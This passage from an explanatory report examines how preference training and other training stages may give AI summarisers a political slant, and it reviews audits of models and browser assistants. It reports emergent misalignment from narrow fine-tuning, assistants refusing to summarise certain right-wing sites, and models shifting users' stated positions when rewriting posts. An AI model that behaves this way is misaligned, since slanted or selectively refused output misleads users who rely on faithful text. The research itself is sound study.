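Both methods limit how much training exaggerates a lean, but neither removes it. Replacing human raters with a model also changes where the lean comes from. Human raters have different tastes, some of which cancel out. If a single judge model supplies all the labels, any bias it has affects every comparison, and there is no dissenting rater to show that another choice was possible. Companies also train general-purpose assistants on many tasks besides summarising, so a model's habits in summaries may come from comparisons made for those other tasks.

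### Were the lessons political?

The copying and length results show that a model can learn a consistent preference its developers never intended, and the arithmetic shows that a slight majority could be enough. They do not show that the raters of 2020 taught their models anything about politics, and there are good reasons to doubt that they taught much. The posts came from forums about private life, and raters had instructions to take the author's side, whoever the author was. The raters came from several countries, so their political views would not have divided neatly along American party lines. An explicitly political feature would also rarely have appeared in enough pairs for the reward model to learn it.

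Raters could also teach a model a value judgment indirectly, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. In the paper's example of the first date at the beach, both the starting model's summary and the trained model's include the questions of what to bring and what to do, but the trained model's adds that the author is "a bit nervous and excited". Most people would call that an improvement, because it conveys more of the post. If training had taught the model to keep people's feelings in its summaries generally, then when condensing the shelter report it would tend to keep whatever the residents said about losing their beds. It would cut the cost and the crime rate first, because nobody feels those in the same way. That would help one side of the council's dispute, although no rater had ever thought about homelessness.

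A single example, which the researchers chose for its brevity, does not establish such a habit, but it would be fairly easy to look for one. Researchers could take several hundred posts about quarrels, swap the genders of the people involved, as Rickman did with the care records, and check whether the reward model still ranks the same summaries first. They could also compare its scores for faithful summaries of council reports, where the summaries differ only in whose interests come first. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they reversed the roles of the people in a summary. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. This shows that the model can tell who did what to whom, but not whether it scores a summary higher for being kinder to one of them.

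## Whether values learned on narrow tasks spread

A habit that a model picks up from summaries of dating posts would matter more if it also changed the model's answers about immigration or abortion. The direct test would be to train a model only on comparisons between summaries and ask it the same political and moral questions before and after. No one appears to have published one. The indirect evidence is mixed. A few dozen narrow examples can shift a model's politics on many topics, but ordinary preference training often leaves a model's stated values nearly unchanged.

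### The nearest published tests

What a model learns from comparisons between summaries carries over to summaries of other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues found that their Reddit-trained models wrote news summaries nearly as good as the reference summaries. But the task was still summarisation, and the researchers measured quality rather than slant.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, gave two open models preference training on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and used a classifier to score how positive or negative the models' summaries were. They report that the scores varied 30–40% less after training. Three people who judged 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained models' versions more neutral. If this is right, preference training can remove anger from a summary regardless of who is angry, which helps the people the anger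 is aimed at.

One result is hard to explain, though. A stronger KL penalty (a higher β) should make the change smaller, but in this study the variation fell by 12% when β was 0.05 and by 65% when it was 0.20. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the penalty itself suppresses emotional words, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model should preserve the words that model uses. The finding is also difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's beach example, where training added the author's nerves and excitement to the summary. It needs replication before anyone relies on it.

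The closest evidence on politics comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Such models are commonly trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, but also on comparisons between chatbot replies, so this result doesn't show what the summaries contributed.

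Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a much narrower task, preferring true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of a model called Pythia and four sets of facts, including science questions and simple facts about the world. Of the 12 combinations, 11 leaned left. About 2% of one set and under 1% of the others was political, and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether the left-leaning statements merely shared phrasing with the true ones. A simple model based only on short sequences of words showed a similar lean for only one of the four sets.

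So training with no political purpose can produce a reward model with a political lean, though the lean was small. In the researchers' regressions, its coefficient was 0.050 points of reward, compared with 0.516 for the public reward models. This comparison is rough because different reward models do not share a scale. The study also cannot establish that the training on facts created the lean, because a reward model gives no meaningful scores before it is trained, so there is no earlier score to compare with. Pythia may already have associated left-leaning claims, such as those about renewable energy, with the kind of text that states scientific facts.

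### Narrow examples that changed a model's politics

Most of the evidence that values spread comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code also made its answers worse on open-ended questions about power, harm and society. They called this emergent misalignment.

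Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models from several developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to the overview in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised one Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The effect also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

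These examples are very different from summaries. Each one shows bad behaviour, so all of them are consistent with a general tendency to behave badly. A preference for clear summaries of posts about dating doesn't suggest a similarly general tendency, or at least not an alarming one.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came closer by using examples that seemed harmless. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each in dry academic prose, once from a right-leaning and once from a left-leaning point of view. The answers were defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one set or the other and asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Its answers shifted in the political direction of the training set, by similar amounts for both sets. Even a deliberately balanced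 set moved the model slightly to the right.

The effect also appeared with data that a company might use. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written like a human-resources consultant's advice, shifted the model to the left about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics set did. A company that wanted a model to discuss performance reviews would have no reason to test its views on foreign policy.

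Tam (2026) offers a possible mechanism in *The Amplifying Mirror*. She found a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text, and strengthening or removing it during writing shifted the model's output. If a model represents partisanship along a single direction, training that shifts it on one topic could also shift it on others. But some of what spreads may be shallow, since Graham and colleagues' right-trained models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road.

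The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and GPT-4.1's partisan score on a standard opinion benchmark moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07. Another experiment shows that political answers can change without a value having spread. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name coastal ones, with about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

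Both copies changed. They often rated their support for America's immigration enforcement agency at 0 on a scale from 0 to 9, whereas the original model answered 5. But they changed in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction, and when Terry asked for explanations, their answers were sometimes incoherent. He suggests that the training may have taught them to express opinions, or just made them less consistent. If he had trained only the Southern copy, its greater support for the right to bear arms might have looked like evidence that it had picked up Southern political views.

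### Why summary comparisons might not have this effect

One argument against spread is that summary comparisons contain too little political signal. This argument has to rest on what the examples have in common, not how many there are, since 50 examples were enough for Graham and colleagues and OpenAI had about 65,000 comparisons. Every answer in the right-leaning economics set leaned right, whereas no one has identified a consistent political lean in raters' choices between summaries of posts about break-ups.

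Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues provide the best evidence for this argument in *Value Drifts* (2025). They trained four small Llama and Qwen models in the usual order, first on example answers to imitate and then on comparisons between a chosen and a rejected answer. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They judged that training on two popular sets of comparisons moved these stances only slightly, and they think this is because the chosen and rejected answers in these sets differ mostly in style and length, and hardly at all in the values they express.

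Two summaries of the same post about a first date seem even less likely to differ in values. But some of the results were more than slight, with one training method raising the average probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier for stances on immigration would also miss an indirect lesson, such as a habit of keeping the author's feelings in the summary.

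Bhatia and colleagues then wrote pairs of answers that differed sharply in values, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, the models' stances moved a good deal, especially towards positions they already tended to support. With the older reward-model method, the stances hardly moved, even when every label favoured the opposite side. In the Llama model they describe, the average probability of a supportive answer on immigration changed by at most 0.02.

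They credit the KL penalty for this, and that penalty is the second argument against spread. They also found that a smaller β allowed more movement, and Ziegler and colleagues had used only 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At such low settings, the arithmetic that turns a 55% lean into 98% predicts a large change. The two training methods lead in principle to the same ideal model, so their different results in this experiment suggest that training with a reward model can stop well short of it.

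Another problem with relying on the penalty is that the 2020 method compares the new model with the starting model only on summaries of the training posts. The penalty discourages unusual summaries but does not directly discourage a changed answer about abortion. It may still limit such changes indirectly, because a model that has changed less on summarisation has probably changed less elsewhere.

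Penalties can also make a model worse at its intended task. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning led a Qwen model to give misaligned answers about 30% of the time. A weak KL penalty reduced this only to 26%. The strongest reduced it to 4% but lowered accuracy on the intended task by 12 points. The experiment used fine-tuning on another model's outputs, not preference training, so the exact figures do not transfer to summaries.

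The third argument is that a model's values are already in place before preference training begins. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, most of the change happened early in the stage when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but made the model more supportive. Most of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and most of the Alpaca ones were supportive, although neither set was meant to teach opinions.

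Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal post, its interpretability team compared production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining (initial training on vast amounts of text) and training on supervised examples. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on safety tests, such as whether they cheated on a programming task. None of these tests was about politics, and the team does not claim that the result holds for other developers' models.

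This third argument is a reason to think preference training might add little to a model's values, but it doesn't show that comparisons between summaries could never affect them. Even if the argument is right, the summaries can still carry a slant from earlier training.

Dilution may matter more in practice. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary examples, the left-leaning effect fell by about half and the right-leaning effect mostly disappeared. A company's assistant is also trained on many other tasks, which similarly dilute anything it learns from summaries. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single narrow subject biases a model's internal activity strongly enough for researchers to work out what the subject was. Such training may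 therefore produce larger effects than a broader mix would.

### Four possible sources of a slanted summary

If a model puts the crime figure first whenever it summarises a report like the one about the shelter, there are at least four places to look for the cause, and checking each one takes a different comparison.

| Possible source | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Give several base models identical later training and see whether the slant varies with the base model |
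| Supervised examples | Train one base model on different sets of examples and see whether the slant varies with the set |
| Preference training | Test one model just before and just after it, then repeat with different raters |
| Deployer's instructions | Run the same model on the same text with and without them |

The last comparison is the easiest, but only the deployer (the company that offers the model to users) may be able to run it, because others often cannot see the instructions. Graham and colleagues ran a version of it by putting five of their economics examples into the standing instructions of the original GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning. This reproduced most of the slant on economics questions but much less of it on other subjects. Deployers' instructions can therefore slant answers on the topics they cover, while a slant that extends well beyond those topics suggests that training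 caused it.

The simplest evidence about pretraining is the content of the text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of training data from three families of open models. For every right-leaning document, there were about 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pretraining text, 6.3 in the supervised examples and 4.5 in the comparisons. The models' positions on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions in their data, and most base models already leaned the same way as the later versions.

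This doesn't show which training stage is responsible, because all the datasets lean in the same direction on nearly every issue. A model that learned its views only from pretraining would match the supervised examples almost as well as one that learned them only from those examples. Fulay and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that base models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. Base models often fail to answer survey questions, which makes their views hard to measure and may explain some of the conflict.

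In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) first compared ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The base models already showed the same difference before any reward training.

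They then trained new reward models on both bases, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed during training but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close, and with a third base model, Qwen, it remained even after that. OpenAI's 2020 dataset was smaller, so the preferences of a reward model trained on it might come as much from its base model as from its raters. One-word answers are very different from summaries, and freedom and love are not opposing political positions. Still, a reward model that scores words about relationships higher might well do the same for a summary that leads with the shelter's residents.

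Evidence from summaries is more limited. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) describes a test that swapped one politician's name for another's in news articles and found consistent differences in the summaries from four models. This suggests that the models represented the two politicians differently, but the test doesn't show which stage of training produced the slant.

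In all these comparisons, the sources of a slant can combine. For example, pretraining might give a model a mild tendency that preference training then amplifies. Removing either source might then remove most of the slant, so it would be meaningless to ask what percentage each caused. A source can also be hard to remove. In a follow-up to its work on Gemini, Google DeepMind's team reported that deleting supervised examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. So if a slant survives such filtering, the supervised examples may still be responsible for it.

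### A proposed experiment

An experiment could test preference training on its own by changing the raters' politics and keeping everything else the same. No one appears to have run this experiment.

1. Recruit two groups of raters from one country, one clearly left-wing and one clearly right-wing, with similar ages, education and proportions of men and women. Give both the same short instructions, and do not coach them to agree with the researchers.
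2. Have both groups compare the same pairs of summaries of the same non-political posts, such as requests for advice about flatmates, dating or dogs.
3. Train two models, one on each group's choices, from the same starting model and with the same settings. Repeat this with several random seeds, because two training runs can differ by chance.
4. Ask both models to summarise news reports about contested issues, and to answer political and moral questions. People who do not know which model wrote what should judge the results, with equal numbers from each political camp.

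The comparison that matters is between the two trained models, since Terry's results show how misleading it can be to compare one trained model with the original. If they differ in the direction of their raters' politics, the possible results are:

| News summaries | Answers to questions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | The raters' values spread beyond summarising |
| Differ | Same | The models learned habits of summarising that favour a side, but not general opinions |
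| Same | Differ | Values spread without affecting summaries, which would be surprising enough to repeat the experiment |
| Same | Same | Any spread is too small for these tests to detect |

Because the last result would be ambiguous on its own, the researchers should train two more models on the same groups' comparisons of summaries of openly political posts. If the tests show no difference even between those two, they are too weak to support any conclusion about posts on dating. Varying β would also help, because a real effect should shrink as the penalty rises.

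Supporters of the clear-standard view could fairly object that OpenAI coached its raters, and that coaching might remove the differences this experiment looks for. A second round with coached raters would address this. A positive result would show only that summaries can spread values, not that they have done so in any particular product. Using language models to play the left-wing and right-wing raters would be much cheaper, but it would test the models' stereotypes of those groups.

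Researchers could begin with the second step alone, and should compare particular features of summaries rather than overall agreement. Suppose that 55% of left-wing raters' choices and 45% of right-wing raters' choices favour summaries that mention the author's feelings first. Two raters from the same group would then agree 50.5% of the time on pairs that differ only in this respect, and two from opposite groups would agree 49.5% of the time. Detecting that one-point difference reliably would require about 40,000 pairs for each kind of comparison, while comparing the 55% with the 45% directly would require about 400 judgments from each group. If the two groups choose the same summaries, researchers don't need to train the models, because both would learn from the same choices.

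## Slant when a model condenses or rewrites one text

Auditing finished summaries can show whether they are slanted, but not which stage of training produced the slant. Several published audits of models that condense a single news article have results that seem to conflict. Depending on the audit, models lean towards the Democrats, frame the news more often than journalists do, shift to the political centre, or remove more slant than they add.

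### Three audits with different answers

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They had four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) summarise each article three times, once from a Democratic viewpoint, once from a Republican one, and once with no stated alignment. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set:

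> P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Here diff measures how well the classifier separates the two sets. A negative P means that the neutral summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic ones, so they presumably lean Democratic. P was negative on all five issues, but the differences were mostly small. The average ranged from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns, and the most negative value for any model was −9.49%, also for guns.

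In their printed example, the article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico. The supposedly neutral summary included the claim that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", and it was nearly identical to the Democratic version.

Pastorino and Moosavi measured how often summaries frame the news. Their 27 systems had produced 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, and three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary presented its article through an identifiable interpretive lens. An expert checked 320 of the votes, with a second expert for difficult cases. The first expert agreed with 78% of the "framed" votes and thought that 16% of the summaries voted "unframed" were framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct each system's framing rate.

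After correction, about 31% of the human-written summaries of health and science stories contained framing, compared with 53% for political stories. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded both rates, and nearly all of them exceeded the rate for political news. Models trained on the BBC's own summaries produced framing less often than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

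The labels don't record which side a framing favours, so this result neither supports nor contradicts a Democratic lean. A summary that turns a finding about burgers into a scandal counts the same as one that blames a party for a recession. The comparison with human writers is also somewhat uncertain, because the expert checked only summaries written by models. If the jury makes different mistakes on journalists' prose, the human baseline is inaccurate. Framed texts also tended to be longer, though the correlation was weak.

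Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine newer models on 1,000 articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right under a scheme from the media-rating company AllSides. Each model wrote a faithful summary, a centrist one, a left-leaning one and a right-leaning one. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. These are the shares that it gave the label the model had been aiming for:

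| Model | Left-leaning | Centrist | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Most of the misses were centrist, and models seldom produced the opposite slant. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they didn't test this.

Their evidence about unprompted drift is weaker. For the five commercial models, the faithful summary's label matched the article's label only 41–44% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the judge or the labels rather than from lost slant. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also did badly on full articles. Its agreement score in a separate test on 12,000 articles implies that it matched the AllSides label about 47% of the time, so even summaries that kept all of the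 slant could hardly have scored higher than that.

### What three browsers did to 13,777 articles

The most recent audit tested the AI assistants built into browsers, rather than models given a researcher's prompt. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) took political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and had the built-in assistant summarise it, producing 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles. GPT-5.2 then labelled each article and summary for ideology, on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and for stance towards each party, as negative, neutral or positive.

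The summaries were fairly accurate. GPT-5.5 rated 83% of the sentences in an average summary as fully supported by the source article and 2.5% as contradicted by it. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, nine contained a made-up claim.

On average, the browsers reduced the slant of 30.8% of slanted articles and introduced slant into 2.6% of neutral ones. The 2.6% appears to be the average of the leftward and rightward shifts, because Xia and colleagues also report that 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3% that did not. A typical browser made about 1,650 slanted articles less slanted and gave a slant to about 440 neutral ones. The overall effect was a reduction in slant, although about two thirds of the slanted articles kept theirs.

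The browsers also differed a great deal. From a set that included 2,477 right-leaning articles, Edge produced only 1,292 right-leaning summaries, while Comet produced 2,469. Chrome and Comet reduced the number of left-leaning texts more than they reduced the number of right-leaning ones.

Two well-known right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, are missing from these figures because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The reason could be technical or legal, but either way, an audit that only examines summaries can't measure the effect of these refusals on readers.

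### Why Republicans lost more praise

The most politically important finding is that the browsers toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

Xia and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation, based on reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They think praise is easier to neutralise than criticism because it often lies in positive wording or one-sided quotation, while criticism tends to be the substance of the article. They add that a summary can easily drop criticism of Democrats because it is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans, whereas criticism of Republicans is more often the article's whole point. In support, they report that 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

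The two patterns together would fit all four percentages, but the overlap can't explain much of the difference. For it to explain why the browsers softened 33.3% of anti-Democratic articles and 22.6% of anti-Republican ones, they would have to soften about 93% of critical articles that also praise the other party and about 11% of those that don't. Such a large gap is hard to believe. Xia and colleagues claim only that the explanation is partial, and they have released their data, so someone could test it by comparing articles that criticise one party without praising the other. In their regression, the different treatment of pro- and anti-Republican articles remains after accounting for topic, article length and the outlet's leaning.

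Another innocent explanation, which they do not discuss, is that labelling errors affect a small group more, and only 835 articles were pro-Republican, while 4,203 were anti-Republican. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 articles praise a party, that the summaries keep all of this praise and add none, and that the judge model labels any text correctly 95% of the time. The judge will label 57 of the 60 articles as praise, along with 47 others by mistake. If its errors on the summaries are independent of its errors on the articles, it will correct most of those 47 mistakes and make new ones, so 46% of the articles it first labelled as praise will seem to have lost it. If 300 of the 1,000 articles had praised the party, the figure would be 15%.

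A judge that misreads an article may well misread its summary too, which would shrink this effect. Such errors move articles in and out of a group without changing its size, so a fall in the total number of texts with a given stance is better evidence of real softening. The last column below comes from the totals that Xia and colleagues report.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Share softened (Chrome / Edge / Comet) | Fall in total (Chrome / Edge / Comet) |
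|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 40% / 53% / 31% | 22% / 44% / 14% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% / 24% / 20% | 19% / 20% / 15% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 38% / 37% / 30% | 17% / 16% / 5% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33% / 37% / 30% | 25% / 33% / 22% |

In Chrome and Comet, the totals for praise and criticism of Republicans fell by similar proportions, so most of the apparent asymmetry in those browsers could be labelling error. In Edge, praise of Republicans fell by more than twice as much as criticism. In all three browsers, anti-Democratic texts declined faster than anti-Republican ones. If criticism of Democrats is often a side theme, as has been suggested, that may explain some of this difference.

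Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really be biased in how it summarises conservative articles. Comet wrote that one article "argues" that blaming Trump for something was misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether" he was responsible. Edge usually introduces its text as a clear, concise summary, but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. This substitution is too rare to account for most of the gap, but it suggests that Edge treats some conservative articles as needing correction.

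Whether Republicans lose out also depends on whether one looks at a single article or the overall balance. A conservative columnist whose article Edge summarises has good reason to complain. But so many of the articles criticised Republicans that softening even a fifth of them makes a large difference overall. If each party's score is the number of favourable texts minus the number of hostile ones, both parties score better in every browser's summaries than in the original articles, and Republicans gain more than Democrats in Chrome and Comet.

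### Baselines, prompts and judges

Much of the conflict between the audits comes from what each one treats as neutral.

| Audit | Compared with | Instruction to the model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | The model's own partisan summaries | Neutral, Democratic or Republican | A trained classifier |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Human-written BBC summaries | Various, from earlier studies | Three OpenAI models |
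| Kennedy and colleagues | AllSides labels | Faithful, centrist, left or right | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Xia and colleagues | The source article | The browser's default | GPT-5.2 |

Vijay and colleagues compare a model's neutral summaries with its own Democratic and Republican ones, so their index can report a lean where there is none. Suppose the neutral summaries sit at exactly 0 on a political scale from −10 to 10. If the model's Democratic summaries are mild, at −4, and its Republican ones are more exaggerated, at 6, the index will report that the neutral summaries lean Democratic. The result therefore depends on how the model portrays each party as well as on any slant in its neutral summaries. The models that Kennedy and colleagues tested had more trouble writing a recognisably right-wing summary than a left-wing one, so their right-wing summaries may be closer to their neutral ones. The same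 index might then report a Republican lean.

The results on guns illustrate how much study design matters. Guns produced the largest Democratic lean in the first audit, but in the browser audit they were among the topics on which summaries shifted furthest to the right. The browsers softened 36% of left-leaning articles about guns and 28% of right-leaning ones. The models were different and the second study had only 162 articles about guns, so both results may be correct, but nobody could predict one from the other. On some other topics in the browser audit, summaries shifted to the left. On immigration, 10% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 2% right-leaning ones.

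The instruction matters because "summarise this" and "summarise this neutrally" are different tasks. A browser's default prompt may include hidden instructions about political topics, and an audit of the product tests those along with the model. The audit therefore better reflects what readers see, but is less useful for predicting what the model would do elsewhere.

Judge models are the hardest problem, because a judge can share the summariser's slant. Suppose both treat −2 on the scale above as the centre, and the judge labels anything within two points of it neutral. An article at 1 is very slightly right of centre, but the judge labels it right-leaning. The model summarises it at −2, and the judge labels the summary neutral. The audit counts this as removing a slant, although the summary is further from the true centre than the article was. The judge also labels an article at −3 neutral,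 so nobody checks whether its summary should have moved.

This could have happened in the browser audit. Microsoft has largely built Edge's assistant, Copilot, on OpenAI's models, and the judge, GPT-5.2, is also an OpenAI model. It may therefore have rated Edge's summaries more leniently than those of other browsers, and Edge seemed to remove the most slant. Xia and colleagues compared the judge with people. It matched a human annotator on 80% of ideology labels and 82% of labels for stance towards Republicans, close to the 79% and 86% on which two annotators agreed with each other. But the sample was 25 articles and their summaries. At the rates in the full data, one or two of those articles would have been pro-Republican, far too few to show whether the judge's errors favour one party.

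Kennedy and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was one of the nine models under test, and they found that all the closed models they tested tended to rate articles as centrist. A judge with this tendency will report a drift to the centre in almost any set of summaries.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also make a summary appear neutral. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore any viewpoint that the author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. This is sensible for a news report, but under this rule an opinion piece that says "the council was heartless" is slanted, while a summary that says "the article argues that the council was heartless" is not. The measured slant can therefore disappear even if the summary keeps every argument. Attributing the arguments to the article is an improvement, but it is a smaller change than removing the slant.

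All four audits are also poor at detecting omissions. The judge in the browser audit labelled each summary separately, without checking it against the article. Summary A of the shelter report omits the 120 residents and opens with crime, but it contains no loaded words and might well pass as neutral.

Researchers could check judges better without much difficulty. They could swap the parties' names in a text and see whether the label changes sides, use judges from several developers, and have people from both political camps label a few hundred texts. They should then report which way the judge's errors lean, because a judge with 80% accuracy could be making random mistakes or consistently favouring one side.

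### Whether softening is neutral

Xia and colleagues see some good in softer news, because partisan reporting can polarise people and negative reporting drives some of them away from the news altogether. But they concede that tone helps convey how urgent or important an event is, and that a softened summary is less faithful to what the journalist intended.

Liscio and colleagues regard that loss as a fault to correct. Using 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the morally charged words, they tested five ways of getting a model to keep the moral framing in a summary of up to 200 words. Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed in 60 articles and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication rated the summaries of 24 of those articles. The figures below are all for Llama 3 70B, which did best in the automatic tests.

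| What the model received | Charged words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a summary | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| A request to preserve moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| A request to list the charged words, then keep them | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| A list from a trained classifier | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| A list from human annotators | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

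Plain summaries lost moral framing, and the experts were considerably more satisfied when the model was asked to keep that framing. Using the classifier's list worked best and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Keeping the most charged words did not produce the best summary, perhaps because fitting them all in crowds out the main points.

A model told to preserve an article's moral framing may also add its own. When the model had to find the charged words itself, the experts said in 23% of their comments on its summaries that it had moralised a passage that was neutral in the article. This fell to 2% when the model was given the classifier's list of charged words. Liscio and colleagues also warn that preserving an article's framing can reinforce its stereotypes, and suggest offering readers a neutral version as well.

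Flat wording can also favour whoever the anger was aimed at. The browsers reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, but fear in only 21% of those that expressed fear. On immigration and crime, they introduced fear into calm articles at least as often as they reduced it in fearful ones, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Fear mostly rose when a summary kept an alarming claim and cut the context around it. So in a report about the shelter, a browser could plausibly drop campaigners' anger at the council and keep the neighbours' fear of crime, even without a rule that favours the neighbours.

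A softened summary can also hide its source's slant. The tone of a partisan article signals to readers that they are getting one side. If a summary keeps the article's selection of facts but makes the tone neutral, readers get the same one-sided selection without that signal.

Quotation avoids much of this trade-off. In Liscio and colleagues' test articles, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the charged words, and the plain summaries mostly dropped them. A summariser still has to choose whom to quote, but that choice is easier to check than tone.

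### Rewriting a post and keeping its meaning

Slant is harder to justify in a rewrite than in a summary, because a rewrite doesn't need to leave anything out. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve people's positions when they polish a social media post or draft one from a given argument. They tested nine models from five families on 13 contested topics, and told the models to keep the voice and meaning of the original.

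Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts on both sides. The bias is the new version's score minus the original's. In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded posts that changed sides when rewritten, reasoning that users would notice and reject them. The remaining posts still shifted, mostly in the same direction across models. In a public summary of the research, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) list shifts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

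Some of this slant does not look political. When Google's Gemma 3 polished Twitter posts, it made them more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism. The classifiers may have partly detected the upbeat style of machine-polished writing. In the invented example that opens the paper, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for education and the model returns "Let's embrace the potential of AI". This enthusiasm still changes the user's position, because it makes hesitant support sound committed.

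The models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how they edited posts, with a correlation of 0.41. They expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but edited posts to be less favourable to it. A company that tests its model by asking it political questions could therefore miss slant in how the model rewrites text.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula that also helps to reconcile the summary audits:

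> y = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here x is the position in the original text, y is the position in the new version, ν (nu) is the position the model treats as neutral, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original survives. Suppose m is 0.8 and ν is 0.6, slightly on the "in favour" side. A post strongly in favour, at 0.9, moves to 0.84, while one strongly against, at 0.1, moves to 0.20. Both become milder, but the post against changes more. A model can therefore moderate both sides and still favour one, if the position it treats as neutral is slightly off-centre.

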